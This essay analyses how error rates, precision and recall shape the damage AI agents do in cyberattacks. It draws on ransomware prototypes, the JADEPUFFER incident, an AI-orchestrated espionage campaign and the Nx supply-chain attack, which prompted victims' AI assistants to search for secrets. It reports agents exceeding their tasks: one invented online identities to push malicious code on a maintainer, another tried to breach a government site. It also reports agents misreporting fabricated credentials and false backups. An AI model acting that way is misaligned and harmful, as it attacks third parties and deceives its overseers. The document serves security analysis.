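# Whether imperfectly accurate AI agents can cause serious harm in security-relevant tasks

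## What accuracy means for an attacking agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act over several steps. It issues a command, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command. Programmers use agents to write and test software. Since 2025 spies and criminals have also used them to break into computer networks, steal data and encrypt it for ransom. By autumn 2026 Google's threat analysts were seeing agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

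Attacking agents often overlook files that matter, report passwords that do not work and write faulty code. If an agent inside a company's network finds six or seven of ten sensitive files, a single accuracy score is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. That also depends on what the attacker wanted the files for and what happens to the other files the agent picks out by mistake.

### Judgements along the attack chain

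An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attack must complete, from first access to final damage. A widely used version is Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which *CAI Fluency* (2025) describes as having seven stages. The first three are reconnaissance (gathering names, addresses and possible entry points), weaponization (pairing malicious code with an exploit, which is a way of using a software flaw) and delivery to the target. Some stages are much harder than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) calls a stage a "bottleneck" if it significantly hinders the attacker and so gives defenders a better chance to break the chain. An agent that often errs at the easy stages but seldom at the bottlenecks is therefore a more capable attacker than its average error rate suggests.

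People and agents can divide the steps of an attack between them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a six-phase operation against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to exploitation, and signed off on what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, testing which stolen credentials opened which services, and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value.

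An attacking agent repeatedly judges which machine to target next, which files are worth taking, which password to try, and whether its last step worked. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs an extortion attack on a database server from the code that the agent ran, and the agent made all of these judgements. JADEPUFFER is the security company Sysdig's name for the operator behind the attack. The agent tried factory-default passwords on a storage system, and they worked. It fetched files whose names suggested credentials, and it wrote comments in its code about which databases would bring the highest return. After creating a hidden administrator account, it tested whether the account could log in.

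Every later step depends on that last check. Anthropic found that in the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to hold credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to verify every result. Google's analysts describe the same fault in exploits that language models write. Help Net Security reports that after official patches for two flaws in the web programming language PHP came out in October 2026, hundreds of demonstration exploits that did not work appeared online, and the security community had to spend time checking each one.

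### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose the network holds 400 files, 10 of them sensitive, and the agent finds 69% of the sensitive ones. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that rate as the "accuracy" of the better of two models tested at New York University. Suppose the agent also flags 5% of the harmless files by mistake, a rate assumed only for this calculation. The counts below are rounded to whole files.

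| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of relevant items, or vulnerable targets, among all those examined | 10 of 400, or 2.5% |
| Recall | Share of the truly relevant items that the agent finds | about 7 of 10 (69%) |
| False negative | A relevant item that the agent misses | about 3 files |
| False positive | An irrelevant item that the agent flags as relevant, or a claimed success that is not one | about 20 of 390 harmless files (5%) |
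| Precision | Share of the items the agent flags that are truly relevant | about 7 of 27, or 26% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the agent classifies correctly | about 377 of 400, or 94% |

The formula for accuracy, as *Cyber Situation Awareness with Active Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2019) gives it, divides all the correct decisions by all the decisions:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / (all items)

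The true positives here are the 7 sensitive files that the agent flags, and the true negatives are the 370 harmless files that it leaves alone. The true negatives account for almost all of the 94% accuracy. A program that did nothing would score 97.5%, because it would leave all 390 harmless files alone and miss only the ten sensitive ones. A program that flagged every file would score 2.5%, and if it then encrypted them, the company would lose all its files. Ranking by accuracy therefore puts the program that does no damage first and the most destructive one last.

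The low base rate causes this, and defenders have long known the same problem in detecting attacks. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds the field still unclear about how low the false-alarm rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless events, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

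The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's agent that searches for rare files. If the ten sensitive files are among 10,000 instead of 400 and nothing else changes, the agent still finds about 7, but it also flags some 500 harmless files, and its precision drops from 26% to about 1.4%. Precision on a small test disk is therefore a poor guide to precision on a company's file server. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends precision and recall for problems of this sort, but warns that both can mislead if the test contains a larger share of rare items than real life does.

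Even with a precision of 26%, a thief who means to read the files now has 27 to read instead of 400, and about one in four is worth having, compared with one in forty before. If ransomware encrypts every file on its list, the 20 false positives barely hinder the attacker, and the victim loses 20 more files.

What the three misses cost depends on how many of the ten files the attacker needs. If the agent finds each sensitive file with a probability of 69%, independently of the others, then:

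- it finds at least one of the ten almost always (it comes away with none about 8 times in a million);
- it finds one particular file 69% of the time;
- it finds all ten about 2.4% of the time.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that does not recognise one kind of file will tend to miss every file of that kind. The first and last figures are therefore less precise than they look. At the same recall, though, an extortionist who can use any embarrassing document is still far more likely to find what they need than a spy who needs one particular blueprint.

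### Task, gain and harm

Even a perfect file search would not show whether an attack did damage. The "success" of an attack can mean that the agent completed its task, that the attacker gained, or that the victim was harmed, and each of these can happen without the other two.

A hacking campaign in autumn 2026 suggests that agents can succeed at their task without causing much harm. HuffPost Greece (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that one hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had got into those of more than 100 companies. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it had no indication that the agents had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the attack had affected only a secondary page with user instructions. Companies have an incentive to understate their own breaches, but if these two accounts are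 right, the agents did what the hacker told them to do, the two companies lost little, and it is unclear what the hacker gained from a page of instructions.

JADEPUFFER was a botched ransomware operation, but the victim still lost its records. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. It had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, without storing or sending it, so according to Clark the victim could not recover the records even by paying. The payment address may also have been wrong. It matches a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which a language model could have reproduced from its training data. The address is also a live wallet, and Clark could not determine whether the operator controlled it. If the operator did not, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

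For gain alone an invented case has to do. Suppose an agent fails to get into a company and fabricates a list of its passwords, and the attacker, who has not checked the list, sells it to another criminal. The agent has failed at its task and the company has lost nothing, but the attacker has been paid. (The buyer has a complaint, but not one to take to the police.)

### Errors sorted by what they do

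Recall and precision measure how often an agent makes errors, but not how serious each error is. Three more terms describe an error's consequences. A fatal error ends the attack, either because nobody can repair it or because defenders stop the attacker. A recoverable error delays the attack or costs the attacker money, but the attack can continue. An aggravating error increases the victim's loss, whether or not the attacker still gains what they sought.

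JADEPUFFER's failed login was a recoverable error. When the agent couldn't log in to an administrator account it had just created, it tested two possible causes, deleted the account, rebuilt it by a different method and logged in. According to Clark, the agent produced the corrected code 31 seconds after the failure. The lost encryption key was an aggravating error, because it meant that nobody could restore data the victim might otherwise have bought back.

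"Fatal" and "recoverable" describe what an error does to the attack, while "aggravating" describes what it does to the victim. An error can therefore be both recoverable and aggravating, as when an agent wipes the wrong database and then moves on to the right one. The same type of mistake can also fall into any of the three categories. With one of the 20 harmless files from the example, the error is recoverable if a thief reads the file and throws it away, and aggravating if ransomware encrypts it. The error is fatal if the file is a decoy that alerts the company's security staff, who then cut off the intruder.

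A good deal also depends on whether the agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the failings listed in the International AI Safety Report 2026 included issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and being unable to recover from simple errors without human help. If an agent can't recover from such errors, a refused login ends the attack unless a person steps in. JADEPUFFER's agent was delayed only half a minute by one. This single case does not show that agents in general now recover so well, but it does show that an error rate alone is not enough to predict how many attacks will fail.

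### Who gives the orders

Human attackers directed the agents in the espionage campaign, the website break-ins and JADEPUFFER. Only the technical work in JADEPUFFER was fully autonomous, though press accounts described the whole operation that way. "A human still set up and pointed the operation," Clark said in Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*. Hindustan Times' *World's first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* reports that Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET saw no evidence that the agent had chosen its target.

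Other agents have attacked real systems without being told to. In August 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, disclosed that an agent under test had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account that the agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report that an OpenAI agent with a simple data-retrieval task tried to break into a government website.

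These incidents are part of the same problem, but the terms apply to them a little differently. No attacker is involved, so the only things to consider are the assigned task and the harm to the system's owner, with no attacker's gain to count. For the person who assigned the task, the break-in is itself the error, and greater skill at hacking makes that error more harmful.

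## Finding sensitive files: what has been measured

Few researchers have measured how well a language model picks out the files worth attacking. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of work on agents in cybersecurity, lists credential access, information discovery and data theft among the attack tasks that still lack research. The 69% recall in the 400-file example comes from one of the few experiments that give figures, a ransomware prototype that a New York University group built in 2025.

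### The New York University experiment

Raz and colleagues wrote a program that carries plain-English instructions instead of finished attack code. It sends the instructions to a language model and runs the code that the model writes back. The program first records what kind of machine it is on and lists the files in the user's home directory. The model picks the files on that list that it classifies as sensitive and tries to extract their contents. It then chooses whether to encrypt those files, copy them to the attacker's server or destroy them, and writes the code to do it. Finally, it writes a ransom note. When a piece of code fails, the model receives the result and tries again.

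The security company ESET announced the prototype as the first AI-powered ransomware, under the name PromptLock, and learned two days later that it was a research project, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, two OpenAI open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. They tried both on a Windows personal computer, a company server and a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they made up ten sets of 200 to 500 files and planted in each set ten sensitive files drawn at random from a pool. The personal computer's pool included a tax return and a prescription history, the server's included access keys and staff records, and the controller's included a firmware update, safety interlock settings and a list of operators'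 badge numbers.

In the table, the figure for the smaller model comes first in each cell. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Environment | Recall | Chosen files on which the damaging action worked | Sensitive files affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% / 83% | 86% / 91% | 67% / 76% |
| Company server | 72% / 78% | 90% / 98% | 65% / 76% |
| Industrial controller | 38% / 48% | 93% / 100% | 35% / 48% |
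| All three | 63% / 69% | 90% / 96% | 57% / 66% |

The larger model therefore damaged or stole about two thirds of the sensitive files, and the smaller one somewhat more than half. These figures are approximate because Raz and colleagues measured the action's success over all the files a model chose, including any harmless ones. The multiplication assumes that the code worked equally well on the sensitive files.

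Almost all the missed files were missed when the models chose which files to read. The programs listed 98 to 99% of the planted files, but the models passed over about a third of those, choosing by file name and location before reading any contents. They did worst on the controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that the models were familiar with the kind of private data people keep on desktops, whereas a file that keeps a machine running may look unremarkable until someone opens it and works out what it does.

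The experiment probably overstates how well the agents find sensitive files on a personal computer, because one planted file was named "Family_SSN_List.csv". People do keep files with names like that, but they also keep passwords in a document called "notes", and the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would find those.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The prototype started on a machine it had already infected, with the user's own access rights and a working connection to its model. It did not have to gain higher privileges or move to other machines, and nobody was trying to stop it. The 66% is thus the share of sensitive files affected when an attacker has already got in and nobody interferes.

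Raz and colleagues also do not report precision. They counted how many of the ten planted files each model chose, but not how many of the other 190 to 490 files it chose. A model that chose half the files on the disk could have reached the same recall. The models may have been more selective than that, as one run described in detail suggests. In that run, on a company server, the larger model identified nine of the ten sensitive files and then encrypted "all 9 identified files". However, this was only one run, and its result was better than the average.

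### Refusals and faulty encryption

The larger model was better than the smaller one at finding sensitive files but much worse at reading them, because it often refused. It extracted their contents in 20% of runs on the personal computer, 10% on the server and 40% on the controller. The smaller model did so in 90 to 100% of runs.

The refusals did little to protect the victim. In the run with the nine files, the larger model recognised that it was being asked for private data and refused to open the files. But the program already had its list of files, and encrypting them did not require the model to have read them. The same model then wrote working code to encrypt them. According to Raz and colleagues, the only consequence of the refusal was that the ransom note was not personalised. The same refusal would have been a much greater obstacle to a thief who wanted the contents sorted on the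 spot.

The smaller model's encryption code ran successfully in eight cases, but it matched the published standard for the cipher in only one of them. The larger model's code was always correct. Most of the smaller model's mistakes were slight, such as reversing the order of bytes, but the files still became unreadable. Raz and colleagues note that an attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to match the mistake, but that in rare cases the encryption would be weak or the files unrecoverable.

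These mistakes can hurt either the attacker or the victim. Weak encryption might let the victim recover the files without paying. But if the attacker never notices the fault, a victim who pays will receive a decryption program that does not work. The victim of JADEPUFFER was in a similar position, because the agent had thrown away the key. Raz and colleagues still count the smaller model's encryption as successful in 80% of the server runs, so "success" evidently means that the code ran and changed the files, whether or not anyone could restore them.

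### Two results that do not fit together

The paper's summary table of success at each stage conflicts with the recall figures. The accompanying text defines successful file selection as finding all ten files. By that measure, the larger model succeeded in 100% of runs on the personal computer and the controller and 90% on the server, and the smaller model in 70% of runs on every device.

These numbers cannot all be right. A model that finds all ten files in 70% of its runs must have a recall of at least 70%, even if it finds nothing in the other runs. But the smaller model's recall on the controller was 38%. All three of the larger model's results are impossible for the same reason. The smaller model's result on the server is possible only if it found almost nothing in its three failed runs.

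The summary table most likely counts a run as a success when the model produced a usable list of targets. The detailed server run supports this reading, because the model missed one of the ten files, yet Raz and colleagues say that extraction was the only task that failed. The recall figures are therefore a better guide to how many files the models found. Citing the summary table as evidence that the larger model finds every sensitive file on an industrial controller overstates its recall by a factor of two.

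*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test by much the same group, using ransomware of the same design and again the model GPT-OSS-20B. The ransomware ran on a file share with 288 files, ten of them planted. The agent took about ten seconds to choose ten files by name, and the whole attack took just under three minutes. The test was meant to evaluate decoy files, which ended both defended runs before any encryption began. Because the model was the same, the recall figures of 63% and 69% are still measurements of models from 2025. Newer models may well do better, especially on the controller, where the task requires more reasoning, but these two experiments cannot show by how much.

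### Whether six or seven files of ten are enough

Raz and colleagues conclude from their averages that the ransomware finds six or seven of every ten sensitive files, which they say may be enough to affect the system. They did not test whether it is enough, since no production line depended on the controller and no victim had to decide whether to pay. The answer depends on how many files the attacker needs and on what the victim can still do without the lost files.

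Suppose that three files on a machine are critical and that the agent finds each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

P(all three) = *p*³

| Recall | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (larger model, controller) | 86% | 11% |
| 69% (larger model, average) | 97% | 33% |

An extortionist needs only one of the three files to threaten disclosure, and so succeeds 86% of the time even at the larger model's lowest recall. An attacker who wants to deny the victim all three files fails nine times in ten at that recall, and two times in three at 69% recall. The code sometimes failed on a chosen file, but accounting for this makes little difference. It lowers the 69% to 66%, at which the extortionist succeeds 96% of the time and the attacker who needs all three files succeeds 29% of the time.

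But destroying files is not always the harder goal. The attacker must find all three files if they are copies of the same records. If they are different settings files and the machine needs all of them to run, destroying any one stops it, and the 86% applies again. Industrial controllers may often depend on their files in this way. Raz and colleagues chose some of the controller's sensitive files because smooth operation depended on them, so the low recall there is less reassuring than it looks.

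The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which they probably aren't. If they were perfectly correlated, the agent would find either all three files or none. With a recall of 48%, its chance of finding at least one file would then be 48% instead of 86%, and its chance of finding all three would also be 48%, instead of 11%.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. If the agent knows the kind of file well on half of all controllers and finds each one there 90% of the time, but finds each only 6% of the time on the other half, its average recall is still 48%. It now finds at least one file 58% of the time and all three 36% of the time. Correlated misses therefore help a victim who fears disclosure and harm one who has kept several copies. The expected number of files found is 1.44 of the three in every case, so we cannot distinguish these situations by average recall.

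### Ransomware that takes everything

Ordinary ransomware does not need to identify sensitive files. It encrypts whatever it can reach, so its recall is close to 100% and its precision is no better than the base rate. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain that criminals settled on this approach because tailoring an attack to each victim used to take too much human work. Encrypting files works on nearly everyone because nearly everyone wants their files back.

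If the aim is to deny the victim their data, selecting files can only reduce the damage. An agent with 69% recall leaves three of the ten sensitive files untouched, along with most of the harmless ones, which the victim may also need. Selecting files doesn't get around backups either, because a company that can restore all 400 files can also restore the seven sensitive ones the agent found.

Attacking only selected files does make the attack less visible. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026) tested its detectors on a few well-known families of Linux ransomware, which sweep quickly through the file system. When one of them flooded the disk with small writes, the detectors soon tightened their restrictions. *Explainable Attention-Based LSTM Framework for Early Detection of AI-Assisted Ransomware* (2026) assumes that attackers can disguise their code but cannot completely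 hide the traces of changing many files. An attack on nine files leaves far fewer traces. In the server run with the nine files, Raz and colleagues recorded little disk or processor activity and network traffic below 30 kilobytes a second.

That evidence comes from one run on a machine without security software. The faint trace was also due more to the small number of files than to the language model, since any program that encrypted only nine files would have left one. The model adds a reason to believe that those nine files are worth encrypting.

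The larger gain is in extortion. Carlini and colleagues point out that some people lose little when ransomware encrypts their computer, because they have backups or keep their files online. Gangs have responded with "double extortion", in which they copy the files first and also threaten to publish them, which backups can't prevent. They currently use fairly simple methods to choose their threats, and often announce that they hold several gigabytes of possibly sensitive data. An agent can read the files and identify the one that the victim would pay to keep private.

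Raz and colleagues expect personalised notes to make victims more likely to pay. Their experiment did not test this, because the researchers judged the notes themselves and no victim received one. A complete run of the attack used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which they estimate cost about $0.70 with GPT-5. An attacker using an open-weight model would pay no fee. They argue that these low costs could make it profitable to attack victims once too small to be worth the effort.

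### Searching mail, photographs and scanned pages

Carlini and colleagues compared how well a language model and conventional software for spotting confidential data could find passwords in the Enron e-mails, about half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of the collapsed American energy company. The conventional software found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70%. The language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. The researchers caution against reading much into the totals, since people e-mailed passwords more freely then, and put more weight on the comparison between the tools.

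The gap between the language model and conventional software widened in other languages. In a test on 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, the number the software found fell to 21 after the documents were translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The number the model found varied by no more than about 6% between languages.

Secrets are harder to find than passwords because they often have no recognisable form. To find them, the researchers sorted the messages by employee, gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone with whom that employee corresponded. The model correctly identified that one man was having an affair with a colleague, from messages in which he discussed groceries and errands with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another. A keyword search would not have revealed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model they tried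 that could do this analysis reliably, and running it over the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

Nobody knows how many other secrets the archive holds, so this search has no recall figure, but a blackmailer needs only one.

False positives can be far more common when the search is for something rare and loosely defined. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million random images from the web for sensitive financial information. It flagged 210, of which 12 (about 6%) contained any. Many of the rest were stock photographs, including pictures of mock credit cards. Precision was much higher when they searched for social security numbers, which have a fixed format. In 83,741 scanned pages from the American government's files on the Kennedy assassination, the model reported 767 numbers, of which 708 (92%) were genuine. A conventional combination of text recognition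 and search software found 142.

A person could check the 210 flagged images in an afternoon. The false positives would matter much more if the agent also wrote the threats, because about 94% of its victims would be threatened over a picture of a fake credit card. An attacker whose agent has such low precision needs a human, or a second, more careful model, to check the results before using them.

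### The Nx compromise

Evidence from real attacks is more limited. Nobody has counted what JADEPUFFER's agent overlooked when it chose among databases, and The Decoder noted in *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* that no outside party had confirmed Sysdig's account. In a better-documented case from August 2025, an attacker gained the ability to publish new versions of Nx, a tool programmers use to build software, and released several containing malware.

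Most of the malware was conventional. It collected access keys from their usual storage locations on each infected machine and published the keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also looked for AI programming assistants installed on the machine, such as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to search for potentially valuable files. The attacker therefore left the choice of files to whichever model the victim used.

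The AI assistants usually failed to write the list of files. GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counts 366 systems on which the malware tried to use an AI tool, and the tool wrote the list on only 95 of them (26%). Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that theft by this method succeeded in under a quarter of cases, but doesn't make clear whether those cases include victims who had no AI tool. The two security companies disagree about how many victims had one, with GitGuardian reporting a third and Wiz about half. Their samples overlapped but were different, so the agreement on a success rate of roughly a quarter is encouraging but may be partly luck.

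Wiz describes several ways the search failed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default settings, which confine it to the folder it is working in, blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Other assistants had run out of credit or were waiting for the user to approve something. In many cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

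Even when the search produced files, few were valuable. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working passwords and keys in more than 20,000 stolen files. If each was in a separate file, fewer than one file in 200 contained one. A file can be valuable without containing a password or key, so the true share of valuable files may be higher. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the request asked for files related to it.

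The attack was very damaging, and most of the damage would have occurred even if the AI search had failed on every machine. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different passwords and keys leaked from 1,079 systems, about half of them still valid at the time. Given Wiz's figure of fewer than 100, conventional code must have taken nearly all of them. The attackers then used stolen GitHub keys to make more than 10,000 private collections of code public, exposing a further 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid.

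These failures are also a clear example of correlated misses. When an assistant refused or looked in the wrong folder, it missed every sensitive file on the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that the 26% of assistants that produced a list had the 69% recall of the New York experiment and that the others found nothing. Average recall would be about 18%. If misses were independent, an agent with that recall would find at least one of three critical files 45% of the time and all three less than 1% of the time. With the failures concentrated on certain machines, those figures would be 25% and about 9%, respectively.

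The New York prototype avoided most of these failures because it used its own model, which its makers had set up and tested. The Nx attacker relied on the victims' AI assistants, which could fail because of refusals, default settings or unpaid bills. That choice partly explains the Nx attack's low success rate, and an attacker who supplies the model can expect fewer machines where the search finds nothing.

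## Errors in real attacks: which stopped them, which did not

An agent's error can stop an attack, cause a recoverable setback or make the damage worse. Which of these happens depends mostly on whether the agent learns that something went wrong, how easily someone can check its claims, whether it can repeat the action, and who bears the loss. An agent that gets a clear error message and can try again usually loses a few minutes. But if an agent deletes a database because it wrongly believes a copy exists, it cannot try again, and the database's owner bears the loss.

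Documented attacks contain many recoverable errors, some aggravating errors and very few fatal ones. Fatal errors are probably more common than these cases suggest, because an agent that fails at the first step seldom leaves enough traces for anyone to write about. Experiments are less prone to this bias because the researchers also see the failures.

### Invalid commands on a test network

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested an agent on a practice network of five Windows servers with simulated staff. The network runs Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts and passwords. The agent starts inside the network, like an intruder who has already got past the outer defences, and tries to take over accounts. Within the agent, one OpenAI model, o1, plans the attack and picks the next task, and another, GPT-4o, writes and runs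 the commands for that task and reports back.

In six runs of about two hours each, an average of 35.9% of the commands were invalid. Some called programs that the machine did not have, some left out a required setting, and others contained values that made no sense. Every run still took over at least one account.

| Invalid commands in the run | Accounts taken over |
|---|---|
| 45.7% | 2 |
| 38.3% | 3 |
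| 37.8% | 3 |
| 34.7% | 1 |
| 31.9% | 1 |
| 27.5% | 1 |

The three runs with the most invalid commands gained control of eight accounts in total, while the three with the fewest gained control of three. Six runs are far too few to show that errors help. Perhaps an agent that tries more kinds of attack makes more mistakes and also finds more ways in. But assuming that the runs with the lowest error rates were the most dangerous would have been wrong here.

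Happe and Cito argue that the errors did little to hinder the agent because it received feedback. Many tools immediately reject a faulty command and return a message about what is missing, and GPT-4o could usually correct the command if the message was clear. With one search tool, it kept choosing the wrong option, which happened to bring up the tool's help page, where it found the right one. It also installed programs that were missing.

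Other mistakes were harder to repair because the tool accepted the command and failed later. Many security tools report a wrong password as a network fault, so an agent that acts on the message looks for a network problem and doesn't correct the password. When GPT-4o could not find the cause, it passed the problem back to o1, which often suggested another approach. A run cost about $23 in model fees on average, including failed commands and repairs.

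Some errors on the network also nearly stopped the agent. To get into an account, the agent often captured a scrambled version of its password, called a "hash", and ran a cracking program that scrambles guesses until one matches. One such program failed in 32 of its 34 uses because the agent gave it hashes in the wrong format. The agent often switched to a different cracking program. In one run, neither program could read one user's hash, so the agent captured it again in a format they accepted, cracked it and gained a working account.

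Sometimes o1 also left out necessary details, telling GPT-4o to crack a particular hash without including the hash. GPT-4o then searched the machine for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again. This took extra time and money, and if it didn't work, the task failed. The attack still went on, because o1 could choose another task. These formatting mistakes and omissions could stop one line of attack, but they ended none of the six runs.

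The agent never recovered from one error, which produced no error message. A file on a shared drive held a note between two employees that hinted at a password. The agent recognised their names but did not connect them with the accounts it had already found or add the hint to its list of possible passwords. Because it never tried a password based on the hint, no tool could report a failed guess.

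Feedback also did not stop the agent from wasting time. In every run it got stuck at least once and set itself the same task more than five times in a row, for example trying to crack a password that was too strong. On average, it ended a run with six or seven promising leads it had not followed up.

An attacker on a live network cannot retry after some mistakes. A few wrong passwords can lock an account, and exploiting a software flaw can crash the machine the attacker wanted to use. Happe and Cito chose this network partly because it reproduces these effects, and they instructed the agent to avoid lock-outs. Without that instruction, more of the agent's errors might have stopped the attack.

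### False passwords and false discoveries

The spies who used Claude against roughly 30 organisations in 2025 had to deal with invented results. Anthropic describes two kinds of false claim, passwords that did not work and "critical discoveries" that were already public, and they differ a good deal in how much they hinder the attacker.

An attacker can easily expose a false password by trying it. The attempt shows within seconds whether the password works, and no expert has to judge the result. Claude did much of this testing itself. It could test a supposed software flaw in much the same way, by attempting the attack and waiting for a signal from the target machine. Such testing usually catches a false claim of this kind at the next step.

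A spy can check a stolen password by trying to log in, but to check whether a document is important, somebody has to read it, know the field well enough to judge it, and find out whether the information is already public. Suppose Claude reports 100 passwords and 100 documents it considers important, and 60 of each are worthless. A simple program can test the passwords in a few minutes. A person who spends ten minutes on each document needs nearly 17 hours, ten of them for the worthless ones.

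Reading the 100 documents also corrects only the false positives. If Claude has marked a valuable document as unimportant, the spy will not find it without reading the rejected documents too, and so ends up with poorer intelligence without knowing it.

Anthropic's two worked examples suggest that the operators spent little time checking Claude's work. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and test a way into a network, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to steal. That is enough time to approve a next step, but hardly enough to judge a large collection of stolen documents. The operators may have left the documents for others to judge, since Anthropic has evidence that they handed their access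 to other teams.

Anthropic calls the invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In this campaign, people were there to catch them, so the errors were recoverable. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions and does not explain why the attacks on other targets failed. Claude may have made errors that stopped the attacks, the defences may have held, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the attackers were finished.

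### Doubts about the espionage campaign

Researchers outside Anthropic were sceptical of this account because few of the intrusions succeeded, the attackers used familiar tools, and Anthropic published no technical evidence. Anthropic's own text supports these points.

The attackers' use of familiar tools is the weakest reason to doubt Anthropic's account. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for scanning networks and cracking passwords, and wrote their own software mainly to connect these programs to Claude. This counts against any claim that Claude invented new ways of attacking. But Anthropic mainly claims that Claude did most of the work, and an agent saves just as much labour when it uses existing tools.

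The small number of successes matters more, because it isn't enough to judge how good the agent was. A handful out of thirty could be a poor or a very good result for a skilled human team, depending on how well defended the targets were. Anthropic says only that the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The most serious problem is that Anthropic published no evidence outsiders could use to confirm the campaign or count the intrusions. Clark's report on JADEPUFFER, by contrast, listed network addresses and other traces that any company could look for in its own records. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, because it is based on the volume and timing of requests to Anthropic's own service. Anthropic also has mixed motives, since the misuse of its model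 is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the model is.

Later cases have resolved some of these doubts. The strongest case comes from OALABS, a group of security researchers who obtained more than 1,000 sessions of an attacker's agents from a server the attacker had broken into. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on another large collection of logs that attackers' AI tools left behind. Axios, which had early access to the Talos research, reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that hackers of all skill levels now develop attacks with AI, mostly closed models, which users cannot download and run themselves.

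Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money, and a state espionage operator, who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These cases are weaker support than the logs that outsiders recovered because they come from the same company as the disputed case.

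The later evidence makes it likely that agents can do most of the technical work of an intrusion. It does not confirm what happened in the 2025 campaign, and the 80 to 90 percent figure remains Anthropic's own estimate.

### What JADEPUFFER's victim could not get back

JADEPUFFER's agent was good at repairing errors it could see. It recovered from several, including a failed login, which it fixed quickly. When a storage system replied in an unexpected data format, the next program the agent wrote could read that format. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) notes that retrying failed steps raised the attack's success rate.

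The agent had no such feedback when it lost the encryption key. The encryption ran without a fault, the agent deleted the originals as planned, and the ransom note was in place. A victim would have discovered the mistake only after paying and asking for the key. Clark treats the encrypted records as unrecoverable, though a copy of the key might conceivably survive if the operator kept a log of what the agent's programs displayed. Some of the faulty encryption code in the New York University experiment also gave no sign of the error when it ran.

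This error harmed the victim more than the operator. The operator might lose a ransom, but a victim who does not know that the key is gone may still pay.

The agent then deleted whole databases, and may have made a second aggravating error in doing so. In a code comment, it described them as valuable and "already backed up" to another server, but Clark found no evidence that it had copied anything there. If it had not, it destroyed data it could have sold or held for ransom, and the victim lost the data too.

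The agent could easily have checked this claim by looking at what was on the other server. In the espionage campaign, a person reviewed Claude's results before the next important step, but Clark's account contains no sign that anyone reviewed this claim.

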